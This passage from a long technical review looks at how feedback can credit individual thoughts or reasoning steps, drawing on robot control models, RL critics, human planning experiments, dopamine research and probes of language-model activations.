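| Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Those the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

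The last two conditions had identical instructions and starting positions. Supplying the correct thoughts recovered 47.8 points of lost success, and all ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. The written thoughts therefore steer the arm, but not completely, since success remained 38 points below normal. Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5–15 points. The inserted thoughts were formatted slightly differently from the model's own, which may have affected the size of the recovery.

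*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provides similar evidence from a robot arm. According to Trinh and colleagues, rewriting the arm's reasoning based on human feedback raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

How much the thoughts matter depends on the task. In an earlier run, swapping the names in the thoughts lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three LIBERO sets, where the image determines more of what the robot has to do. Missing thoughts also do less harm than wrong ones. When Yin and colleagues hid the thoughts in ordinary tests, success fell by only half a point, but replacing them with random text lowered it from 96.8% to 85.1% in the model trained only by imitation. The model seems to use a thought if there is one and otherwise to rely on the image and the instruction. On tasks where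 the image and instruction are enough, many thoughts will get credit for successes that would have happened without them.

### What a result can reveal about a thought

A result carries information about a thought only if the policy sometimes writes a different thought in the same situation, so that there are results to compare. The thought must also change what the robot does, and that change must affect whether the robot succeeds.

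A small calculation shows how quickly the information can disappear. Suppose a thought matters only because it influences which object the arm reaches for. Let k be how much more often the arm reaches for the right object after a correct thought than after a wrong one. Let e be how much more often an attempt succeeds when the arm reaches for the right object. The correct thought then raises the success rate by

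k × e

If k is 0.5 and e is 0.4, the difference is 0.2. With a success rate of around 50%, the robot needs about 13 attempts with each thought to reduce the noise to the size of that difference. If the thoughts have little effect on what the arm does and k is 0.1, the difference is 0.04 and the robot needs about 310 attempts with each. At 200 seconds per attempt, comparing two thoughts in one situation takes an hour and a half in the first case and 35 hours in the second.

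Thought collapse removes the variation, so no number of attempts would help. In most LIBERO tasks, k is probably small because the image determines much of the movement. A clumsy robot has a small e, since it often fails even when it reaches for the right object.

The final answer can also be right when the reasoning is wrong. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) found this in a task without a robot, where a model reads what a person wants to do and draws a box around the object they need. After training with rewards for the box, the model sometimes boxed the correct object although its reasoning pointed to a different one. Sun and colleagues add rewards based on the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. No one has to label the reasoning, but the method does require a correct answer.

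Another way to link success to the wording of a command is to freeze the policy that controls the robot and train only the model that writes the command. *VLA Grounder* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a person's instruction, with task completion as the reward. The robot succeeded more often on two simulated benchmarks, and the improvement must have come through the rewritten instructions because nothing else was trained. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) sets up the same problem with a reward of 0 or 1, and narrows the choice of commands because an open search would take too much real-world practice. These methods make it easier to judge a command by whether the robot succeeds, but they reveal less about the reasoning behind it, since good and bad reasoning can lead to the same command.

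### Three possible causes of a failure

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R³*, also keep the robot's movement policy fixed, but they decided against training on final success. A vision-language model with four billion parameters reasons in writing, then gives the policy a short instruction to carry out, such as "push the blue cube to the green star". Each task takes many such steps. If the task fails, the reasoning may have been poor, the instruction may have been ambiguous, or the policy may have followed a clear instruction badly. Collecting enough attempts to tell these apart would take substantial resources.

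Suppose the reasoning is right 80% of the time, the instruction is clear 90% of the time, and the policy carries it out correctly 60% of the time. If these are independent and success requires all three, 43% of attempts succeed. The reasoning is wrong in 20% of attempts and 57% of attempts fail, so about a third of failures involve wrong reasoning. Training that penalized the reasoning after every failure would penalize correct reasoning in the other two thirds. If the policy carried out 95% of instructions correctly, wrong reasoning would be involved in 63% of failures, so a failure would be stronger evidence that the reasoning was wrong.

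Wu and colleagues instead reward the model for choosing the instruction an expert chose. They developed the method on Language Table, a simulation in which an arm pushes coloured blocks into patterns. Training has two stages:

1. The model imitates the reasoning and instructions that Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote while directing the arm. This covers 256 attempts at each of six kinds of task. Failed attempts are included because they contain mistakes and recoveries.
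2. The model sees moments from Gemini's successful attempts at nine kinds of task, without Gemini's reasoning. It writes its own reasoning and instruction, and a larger model judges whether the instruction matches Gemini's and whether the reasoning explains it. A variant of GRPO trains the model on these scores.

The arm doesn't move during the second stage. Training instead scores each instruction by its agreement with an expert, which Wu and colleagues call a surrogate objective. Physical success matters only for selecting which of the expert's attempts to use. Each instruction gets its own score regardless of what the arm would have done next. This avoids the three-way ambiguity, but it also means the model can't learn that an instruction the expert liked doesn't work well with this arm, or that a different one works better.

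The baseline model imitated the expert's instructions without any reasoning. The reasoning model did better on all five kinds of task that neither model had trained on, averaging 40% against the baseline's 32%. Versions of the baseline that had also trained on Gemini's reasoning, but didn't write any when directing the arm, averaged 34%. On the tasks used in training, the results were mostly similar, though the reasoning model was much better at arranging blocks in a V (69.2% against 40.9%) and worse at one other task (47.8% against 58.1%).

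The proxy sometimes failed to match actual success. On one unfamiliar task, placing blocks along a diagonal line, the model succeeded 37.8% of the time after the first stage and 30.9% after the second. Wu and colleagues explain that the expert and the original model tended to choose different kinds of instruction on this task, and that training moved the model towards choices that worked less well.

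They also tested a simulated two-armed robot that packs groceries. Here they skipped the first stage and gave the model a reward of 1 when its instruction exactly matched the label on a human operator's demonstration. On 12 unfamiliar tasks, the trained model succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for imitation without reasoning and 23.3% for the original model with reasoning.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model was using its reasoning by cutting that reasoning short. Success at making a V fell from 69.2% to 59.4% with at most 100 tokens of reasoning, to 26.6% with at most 50, and to 20.3% with none. Part of this drop probably occurred because removing a step the model had learned to rely on disrupted it, since the model trained without reasoning succeeded 40.9% of the time. Removing the reasoning made almost no difference on the task of clearing half the table.

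### A critic for each turn

A critic might give feedback before the task ends while keeping that feedback tied to real success. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for a three-billion-parameter agent that performs simulated household tasks and controls a simulated arm. On each turn the agent describes what it sees, reflects on what has happened, makes a plan and acts. Zhang explains in his survey that credit assignment for such an agent involves identifying both which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within that turn.

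The critic in ERA works on the first level, predicting the reward still to come from the situation at the start of each turn. Generalised advantage estimation combines the changes in its predictions into one advantage per turn, which all the tokens in the turn share. On unfamiliar tasks, training with this critic gave higher success rates than training with one that made a prediction for every token, at 60% compared with 48% on household tasks and 43.8% compared with 35.4% with the arm. Chen and colleagues argue that single tokens mean too little for their values to be learned reliably.

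The drawback is that a good thought followed by a bad action receives the same credit as the action. Predicting success once more, after the thought and before the action, would separate the credit for each, as in the example of the dropped cup. A critic that values every token already makes this extra prediction, and it did worse. Separating the credit helps only if the critic can predict success from the thought accurately enough.

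ERA's results also depended on rewards for more than task success. The agent gained reward for reaching subgoals and lost it for attempting impossible actions. When controlling the arm, it also gained or lost reward depending on how well its written description of the scene matched the simulator's record. This last reward scores part of the reasoning directly, but a physical robot has no such record to check against. With a reward for success alone, the household agent reached 46% instead of 60%, while the arm, whose tasks are shorter, lost only about 2 points. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) also combines rewards for grounding, actions and outcomes, and relies on a program that checks how far the task has progressed.

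The agent also needed to know a lot before practice could help. Chen and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations, written reasoning and questions about the environment. When they began with reinforcement learning instead, the agent never succeeded at any task.

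## How do people and brains judge whether a thought was worth having?

People also have to learn how to think from results that say little about their thinking. A good journey may result from careful planning, luck, or habit, and nobody rewards the planning itself. Thinking also takes time, so even a correct thought may not be worth having. The theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason, defines when a thought is worth the time and effort it takes. Psychologists have used that definition to study how people learn to plan and to teach them to plan better. Neuroscientists have looked for a critic in the brain.

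### Thinking as a decision

Suppose someone has to get to an airport. The train takes 60 minutes. Driving takes 30 minutes if the road is clear, which happens 60% of the time, and 90 minutes if there is a traffic jam. Driving takes 54 minutes on average, so without further thought it is better to drive.

Checking the traffic takes 2 minutes. After the check, the person will drive if the road is clear and take the train if it isn't, so the journey will take

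0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 minutes

on average. The check saves 12 minutes and costs 2, so its *value of computation* is 10 minutes. If the train took 100 minutes, it would be slower than driving even in a jam. The check could then never change the decision, and its value would be −2.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, distinguish the *object-level* problem of choosing an action in the world from the *metalevel* problem of choosing what to compute first. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had formulated the metalevel problem around 1990 and used it to control a program's search for moves in the board game Othello. It has the same form as a reinforcement learning task:

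- The states are beliefs, such as "the road is clear with probability 0.6".
- The actions are computations, plus the choice to stop thinking and act.
- Each computation changes the belief and earns a negative reward equal to its cost.
- Stopping earns U(b), the expected reward of the best action under the current belief b.

If the person will act right after computation c, its value is

VOC₁(b, c) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

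where b′ is the belief after the computation. In the airport example, this is −42 − (−54) − 2 = 10.

This one-step formula can stop a thinker too early. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, with a payoff of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Each moment of thought produces one piece of evidence. A first piece of evidence for a rise makes the probability of a rise 2/3, so the expected payoff is 1/3. A second piece will either agree with the first or produce a tie. Neither result makes "fall" the better prediction, so the one-step value of the second piece is zero, minus a penalty for the extra thinking. But a third piece could break a tie, and a person who plans to look for one if there is a tie can expect a payoff of 0.4. The full value of computation includes this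 gain because it is calculated as if the thinker will continue in the best possible way.

Computing the full value exactly is usually impractical. Callaway and colleagues wrote a program that learns to approximate it by combining the one-step value, the value of knowing everything, and the penalty for thinking. On the prediction task, the program came within about 5% of the best possible performance. When the penalty was low enough for more than one piece of evidence to be worthwhile, it did about 20% better on average than the one-step rule.

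### A reward for changing the plan

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, propose that people learn a similar skill by trial and error. Because the outside world rarely rewards planning, they suggest that the brain produces its own reward each time a planning step turns up useful information. They call it a *pseudo-reward*:

PR = E[R | new plan, b′] − E[R | old plan, b′]

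The old and new plans are the ones that looked best before and after the step. Both terms use the new belief b′, so the pseudo-reward measures how much the person gains by changing plans.

This differs from the TD error, which here is the change in the expected journey time. In the airport example, the old plan is to drive:

| Result of the check | Probability | Change in expected journey | Pseudo-reward |
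|---|---|---|---|
| Road clear, still drive | 60% | 54 to 30 minutes, so +24 | 0 |
| Traffic jam, take the train | 40% | 54 to 60 minutes, so −6 | 30 |
| Average | | +12 | 12 |

Both measures average to the benefit of checking, before subtracting its cost, but they credit different events. The TD error is negative when the check turns up a jam, even though checking helped only in that case. The pseudo-reward is never negative, because the new plan is by definition at least as good as the old one under the new belief. A learner therefore still has to subtract the cost of thinking.

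He and colleagues used a computer game to study how people learn to plan. The player moves a spider through a maze, where each location adds or subtracts a hidden number of points. Clicking on a location reveals its number for a fee, and the researchers count each click as one step of planning. They divided 208 people into four groups with different stakes and fees. Under the one-step formula, the first click improves the route by an average of 160 points when the stakes are high, but only 2 points when they are low.

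| Points at each location | Fee per click | One-step value of the first click | Average clicks per round | Trend over 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 100 | 5 | 155 | 5.58 | Rising |
| −1,000 to 100 | 1 | 159 | 5.69 | Rising |
| −6 to 6 | 5 | −3 | 0.64 | Falling |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.59 | Falling |

People learned to plan more where planning was valuable and less where it wasn't. The fee made little difference at high stakes, as the formula suggests. The analysis excluded 15 people who never clicked, although never clicking is a sensible strategy when the fee for a click is 5 points and the gain is 2.

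We can't tell from this behaviour whether people learned from pseudo-rewards, so He and colleagues fitted eight learning models to the number of clicks each person made in each round. The models differed in whether they used pseudo-rewards, whether they had a separate rule for stopping, and how they learned. Some adjusted the planning strategy directly, as a policy gradient does, and others learned to predict the value of each computation.

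The most successful model, a policy gradient with pseudo-rewards, best described an estimated 25% of people, compared with 18% for the same model without pseudo-rewards. It had an 88% probability of being the most common of the eight models. But together, the four models with pseudo-rewards described 49.6% of people, no more than the four without. The evidence for policy gradients was stronger, at 77%. The comparison also tested only how many clicks people made, not which locations they chose to reveal, and a signal that scores individual planning steps should matter most for that choice. So people learn how much to plan, but it is still unclear whether they reward themselves for useful thoughts along the way.

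### Teaching people with feedback on their planning

Even if the mind doesn't produce such rewards, a teacher can supply them. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a computer tutor for a version of the spider game with three moves per round. The first location on a route is worth up to 4 points, the second up to 8 and the last up to 48, and any of these values can be negative. Each click loses the player 1 point. The best strategy is to look at the far ends of the web first and start moving as soon as a 48 appears.

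The game is small enough for a program to calculate Q(b, c), the expected final score after planning step c if the player continues perfectly. The tutor then scores each click by

loss(b, c) = (largest Q available) − Q(b, c)

This loss is the step's advantage under the best possible strategy, with the sign reversed. The best click has a loss of zero. After any other click, the player waits at least 2 seconds, and longer for larger losses, while the tutor highlights the locations worth revealing. A player who moves without any planning waits 42 seconds.

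A second group received feedback on their moves instead. If their first move was not the best, they also had to wait, and the tutor told them which way they should have gone. A third group practised without feedback. After ten practice rounds, everyone played without help. A score of 0 matches choosing a route at random, and 100 matches the best strategy or a close approximation.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
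|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Planning a flight with five stops | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The same flight task, a day after practice | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Practice and test in a web with equal stakes everywhere | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Each row is a separate experiment. In the first four, people who received feedback on their planning did significantly better than both other groups. In the first experiment, they started by inspecting a far end in 98% of test rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups. This difference accounted for the whole improvement.

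In the first experiment, feedback on moves was no better than no feedback. One likely reason is that the tutor judged moves using all the hidden numbers. A player who guessed the right direction escaped the penalty. Advice to go left was also useless in the next round because the numbers had changed, while "look at the far ends first" applied in every round. Move feedback had some of the same faults as an outcome reward, even though it arrived after the first move and included a correction.

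The road trip had the same structure as the spider game but looked quite different. There, the advantage over move feedback was small enough to be due to chance, even with more than 200 people in each group. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy they had learned in places where it was no longer especially effective, so they seem to have learned a particular way of planning but not when to use it.

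Callaway and colleagues also tested the two parts of the feedback, the penalty and the correction, separately. With both, people scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 without feedback. The penalty alone gave 77.7 and the correction alone 71.8, neither significantly different from no feedback. These results differ somewhat from those of Wei and colleagues, whose card-playing model improved with corrected thoughts but not with ratings. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) reports that in an earlier study by Lieder's group, people who watched videos of the best sequence of clicks learned as well as people who received immediate feedback. So once someone knows the best strategy, step-by-step scoring isn't the only way to teach planning.

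The tutor's feedback on which clicks were useful came from a program that had solved the game in advance, rather than from learning through wins and losses. The experiments are therefore good evidence that accurate feedback on thinking can teach people more than feedback on their moves, but they don't show that people could learn to produce such feedback from results alone. Solving the game in advance also quickly becomes impractical, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of locations. Consul and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the problem in two, first choosing a destination and then planning the route to it. Demonstrations of the resulting strategies improved people's planning in tasks of up to eight steps, where earlier methods had failed.

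### Dopamine as a prediction error

If the brain has a critic, its best-known output is the activity of dopamine neurons. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of these neurons in monkeys with the TD error. When a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice, the neurons fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal always came before the juice, they fired in a burst after the signal and did not respond to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

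A TD error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the monkey's prediction is normally near 0. The signal raises the prediction to 1, so the error is about +1. If the juice then arrives, the error is 0, and if it doesn't, the error is −1. Later experiments found that a signal followed by a reward half the time produces a response roughly half as large, and so does the reward when it comes.

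The usual interpretation places the rest of the learner in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their main input structure, the striatum, receives signals from most of the cortex and a dense supply of dopamine. In this view, one part of the striatum acts as the critic and another as the actor, and dopamine carries the error that trains both. This is a simplification, since some dopamine neurons become more active when something unpleasant happens.

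*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) challenges the basic interpretation of dopamine as a prediction error. It proposes that when a reward arrives, the brain looks back to work out which events tended to precede it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. A standard prediction error should stay the same or shrink as the mice get used to the drops, but the dopamine response grew.

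Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the TD account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the odour declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second odour signalled them. The backward-looking model didn't predict this difference. TD learning could explain it, but only if the model represented the time between trials in a suitable way. This makes the dispute hard to settle, because a TD model's predictions depend on what the researcher assumes the animal can distinguish.

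The dispute is about how animals learn about odours, sounds and drops of liquid. Even if the TD account is right about these, it doesn't follow that dopamine also scores thoughts, which have no immediate result that experimenters could control.

### A scorecard for thoughts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that the brain does score thoughts. He describes the idea in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) as his own framework, and doesn't present it as a consensus among neuroscientists. It divides the work among three parts:

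- The *Thought Generator*, mainly the cortex, produces the current thought. This can include what the animal perceives, what it is doing and what it expects to happen.
- The *Thought Assessors*, mainly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, predict what the thought will lead to.
- The *Steering Subsystem*, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that respond to these predictions and to signals from the body.

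One Thought Assessor predicts *valence*, by which Byrnes means how motivating a thought is more than how pleasant it is. This assessor corresponds to the critic in reinforcement learning. Hundreds of smaller assessors predict bodily reactions, such as salivation, nausea or a racing heart. Byrnes estimates that in rodents the valence assessor takes up perhaps 20% of the striatum and related areas, while each of the others takes up a tiny fraction of 1%.

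The Steering Subsystem uses these predictions to assign the thought its actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists, and if the thought is a plan, the animal carries it out. If the valence is negative, the animal drops the thought and another takes its place.

The innate circuits set the actual valence differently depending on how much evidence they have. Suppose someone gets up to fetch candy from a shelf. During the walk, the brainstem has no evidence of its own about whether this is a good idea, so it *defers* to the valence assessor and adopts its guess. The person keeps walking because the guess is positive. When the candy reaches the tongue, taste signals go directly to the brainstem, which can then *override* the guess with its own value. Any difference between the two trains the assessor. The brain may blend these two modes instead of switching between them.

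As long as the innate circuits defer to the assessor's guess and the thought stays the same, the guess is its own target and the assessor learns nothing. If the thought changes, the new guess becomes the target for the old one, much as in TD learning. Unlike in standard TD learning, the assessor learns to predict the next override rather than the sum of all later rewards. The two are the same for a task with a single reward at the end.

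This suggests how a brain might avoid the slow, step-by-step spread of credit in simple TD learning. The thought "I'm getting the candy" can stay in mind from the first step towards the shelf to the first bite. The override then trains the assessor's response to that thought directly, without working back through every moment of the walk. With enough repetition, walking to the shelf can itself acquire a positive valence. It is then a habit, and the person may set off without thinking of candy.

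### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Byrnes supports this division of labour with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge at the University of Michigan. Their rats had never been short of salt. Occasionally, a small stick came out of the cage wall while a sound played. Eight seconds later, the stick withdrew and a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon dreaded the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall to get away from it.

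The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. The next time the stick appeared, the rats ran over, jumped on it and gnawed at it. They received no salt water this time, and had never tasted it while deprived of salt. The experiment is often called the Dead Sea salt experiment because the water was about as salty as the Dead Sea.

A critic that stored only a single number for the stick couldn't explain this. Every earlier experience would have made that number more negative, and it could have risen only after the rat tasted salt in its new condition. Something in the rat's brain must have predicted salt in particular, and something else must have evaluated that prediction based on what the body now needed.

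In Byrnes's account, a Thought Assessor learns that the stick means salt is coming and makes the same prediction before and after the injection. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that the taste of salt is good when the body lacks it, so after the injection it gives the same prediction a different valence. Natural selection could have produced this rule because a lack of salt can be fatal, so learning the rule by trial and error is risky.

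Another classic experiment seems to show the opposite. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected, so that neither delivered anything. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as though they didn't know that sugar water would quench their thirst. Other rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training strongly preferred the lever.

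Byrnes thinks the main difference is time. The salt spray followed the stick directly, but a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the drink, open a flap and start drinking. Predictions of bodily reactions may fade over a few seconds or a few intervening steps, while predictions of valence reach much further ahead. If so, the innate rule about thirst never receives the prediction it needs while the rat is still at the lever, and the rat has to rely on the valence assessor, which must learn from experience that sugar water is good when the rat is thirsty.

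An unplanned result from Balleine's early work supports this. Some rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were then tested when full. They still pressed the lever often but didn't open the flap to the food. Their behaviour matched their bodies' needs close to the food but not a few steps earlier. Experiments in 1995 confirmed that experience matters more for distant results than for immediate ones.

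Dickinson had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close enough to see it. In 2026, Byrnes added that his account had oversimplified this case. After Dickinson tasted the watermelon again and gagged, even thinking about it from a distance would probably have made him feel sick, so some predictions of bodily reactions seem to reach further in people than the account allowed.

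### Other explanations

Byrnes himself offers another possible explanation for the salt experiment. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their feed must have contained a little salt. An ordinary valence assessor could then have learned that salt is good when the body needs it, and applied this to the much saltier water. He considers this less likely, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

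Peter Dayan and Berridge proposed another explanation in 2014, that the rats' reaction is *model-based*, meaning that the brain predicts the outcome and works out its current worth instead of looking up a stored value. Byrnes objects that this term covers two very different things, an innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem and a model of the world that the cortex learns over a lifetime. The disagreement is partly about words, since in both accounts the brain predicts a specific outcome and judges it by the body's present state. Recording or disabling particular groups of neurons would test the two accounts better than watching what rats do, and Byrnes himself ranks behavioral experiments low as a source of knowledge about the brain. He has also withdrawn much of *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, his first account of the experiment, written in 2020, because of "lots of mistakes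 and confusions".

The explanation based on time is also imprecise. A reader's comment on Byrnes's article points out that it could refer to how far back the brain assigns credit after a reward, how quickly a prediction spreads to earlier events with practice, or how strongly an animal reacts to something it imagines happening an hour from now. A small assessor might also fail to recognise a complicated plan, whatever the delay. These possibilities would lead to different results if an experimenter changed the delay, the amount of training or the number of steps.

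A person's values are also not the same as whatever the critic would reward. Most people don't want to try heroin, even though taking it would produce a very strong response. Part of what they want lies outside the critic, in the plans and habits they have built up over their lives and in what they know about addiction.

Daydreaming may be the hardest problem for the hypothesis. If the assessors reward thoughts of good things, vividly imagining a cake should score higher than looking for a cash machine to get money for the eggs needed to bake one. People do daydream, but they also carry out long, tedious plans. One possible answer is that the cortex represents realistic plans differently from fantasies, and that the assessors learn early in life which of the two usually leads to an actual cake. They would still give fantasies some credit, because fantasies sometimes turn into plans. This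 would make the assessors sensitive to how likely a thought is to produce results, as a good critic should be, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which signal in the cortex they would use to distinguish plans from fantasies.

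## Can a language model criticise its own reasoning as it goes?

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of what happens when a brain judges a thought. In a language model, researchers can read every number the network computes, change some of them, and run the model again. They have looked for self-criticism in three places:

- *Hidden activations* are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. A forecast of success could exist there even if it never appears in the output.
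- An *output head* is a small extra layer that turns those activations into a score. Reward models and the critics used in PPO usually have one.
- Words are the third place, as when a model writes "this step is wrong because the discount leaves 80%, not 20%".

An output head gives a number without a reason, and someone has to train it. For the other two places, the question is instead whether the model doing the reasoning can already tell when it is going wrong.

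### A forecast hidden in the activations

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, 2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a small network that reads the activations of one layer and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. They used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next. They then tested the probe on the question alone, before the model began its answer.

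To find out which activations mattered, the researchers removed the inputs that the probe weighted least. With less than 1% of the inputs left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*. A "neuron" here is one position in the list of activations, and the comparison with the brain is only an analogy.

The probe's forecasts were only modestly accurate. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, called the AUC, and asking the models how confident they were gave 52%. But the length of the question alone gave 62%, so much of what the probe detected may have been simple signs of difficulty. Once the model had finished its answer, the AUC was mostly above 80%.

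The most striking result came from switching the value neurons off. A seven-billion-parameter model normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut this to 20.3% on average over four layers, and to 1.2% in the worst of them. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of those layers, the researchers also compared different kinds of task:

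| Test | Normal accuracy | Value neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (recalling facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Reasoning suffered but recall didn't, as one would expect if these neurons help to guide reasoning. General damage could also explain the result, because a long solution gives a damaged network many more chances to go wrong than a one-line answer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call this evidence preliminary and name two confounds: a probe trained on other attempts might pick out different neurons, and the value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations. Switching off some well-known groups of large activations did much less harm, which makes the second confound less likely but doesn't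 rule it out.

Even a perfect probe would only show that the information is present in the model. A spectator may be able to predict from a runner's breathing whether she will finish the race, but her breathing isn't her own judgement of how the race is going, even though she couldn't finish without it. To show that a model uses value neurons as a critic, researchers would have to raise or lower the forecast in those neurons and see whether the model then keeps or abandons its line of reasoning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou leave this kind of steering to future work.

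They also trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success, using labels from repeated completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The probe again needed only a small share of the activations, which the researchers call *dopamine neurons*, after the cells whose firing resembles a TD error. In their examples, one such neuron peaks when the model finds the key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The relationship is much weaker on average. For one model, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was about 0.28 across all layers, even though the test included only paragraphs that moved the chance of success by more than 0.3.

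This weak signal was still useful for choosing between steps. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations and the probe picked one. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% for a random pick and 67.3% for the continuation that the model itself estimated was most likely to be correct. The activations therefore contained information about the steps that the model's own estimates mostly didn't reflect, but extracting it required a probe trained on measured success.

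In 2025, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues reported a related finding in Llama 3 70B, a much larger model. Some of the model's internal features closely matched TD errors while it solved simple reinforcement learning problems described in its prompt.

### Turning a failure into a written lesson

Written criticism does not require access to activations. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task and an evaluator decided whether it had failed. After a failure, a language model read the record of the attempt and wrote a short lesson, for example that the agent had tried to heat a pan it had never picked up. The agent started again with the lesson in its prompt. Its memory held one to three lessons, and its weights never changed.

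Reflexion tested whether an agent could improve by writing lessons from its failed attempts, using 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Under one simple rule, the agent had to stop and write a lesson if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of retries, while an agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. In a test on factual questions, the model did better when it could see its last attempt, and adding a written reflection improved its score by another 8 percentage points.

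Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the model can evaluate itself. Agents still use it. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes one with the same loop and a memory of three lessons. But a lesson affects the agent only while it is in the prompt. *Re-ReST* (2024) moved the lessons into the weights by training a second model to write reflections and improve the agent's outputs, then training the agent on a mixture of its own outputs and the improved ones.

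### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in hand

Newer methods don't need the model to write a lesson. In *self-distillation*, the model re-evaluates its own attempt after seeing the feedback, and training uses the resulting change in each token's probability. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger one. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that in self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is the extra information in its prompt.

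Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, score each token by

Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the attempt up to that token. The score is positive if the token looks more likely after the feedback and negative if it looks less likely.

In one example, a model was asked to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its answer with this feedback, it gave the end of the range a lower probability, while most other tokens scored near zero. If the feedback lowers the probability of the plus sign from 0.9 to 0.09, that token scores log(0.09/0.9), or about −2.3.

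Rereading also gives new probabilities for the tokens the model could have written instead. Training pushes the model towards all of these probabilities, so it learns what to write as well as what to avoid. This needs no extra attempts, and rereading a text is much faster than writing one.

Feedback can be an error message, a failed test or, when only the score is available, a successful attempt at the same question. On recent programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when the token scores were averaged into one score per attempt, so the richer feedback helped even without credit for individual tokens. Error messages are also informative before the first success, when outcome rewards are all zero.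 On very hard problems, training on each problem separately found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

The teacher has to change slowly. When the teacher was always the current model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With a copy that lagged behind the student as teacher, accuracy reached about 49–51%. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) also recommends a lagging copy for stability. The model must also be able to use feedback. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned less from self-distillation than from GRPO.

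### Why a change of opinion isn't a value

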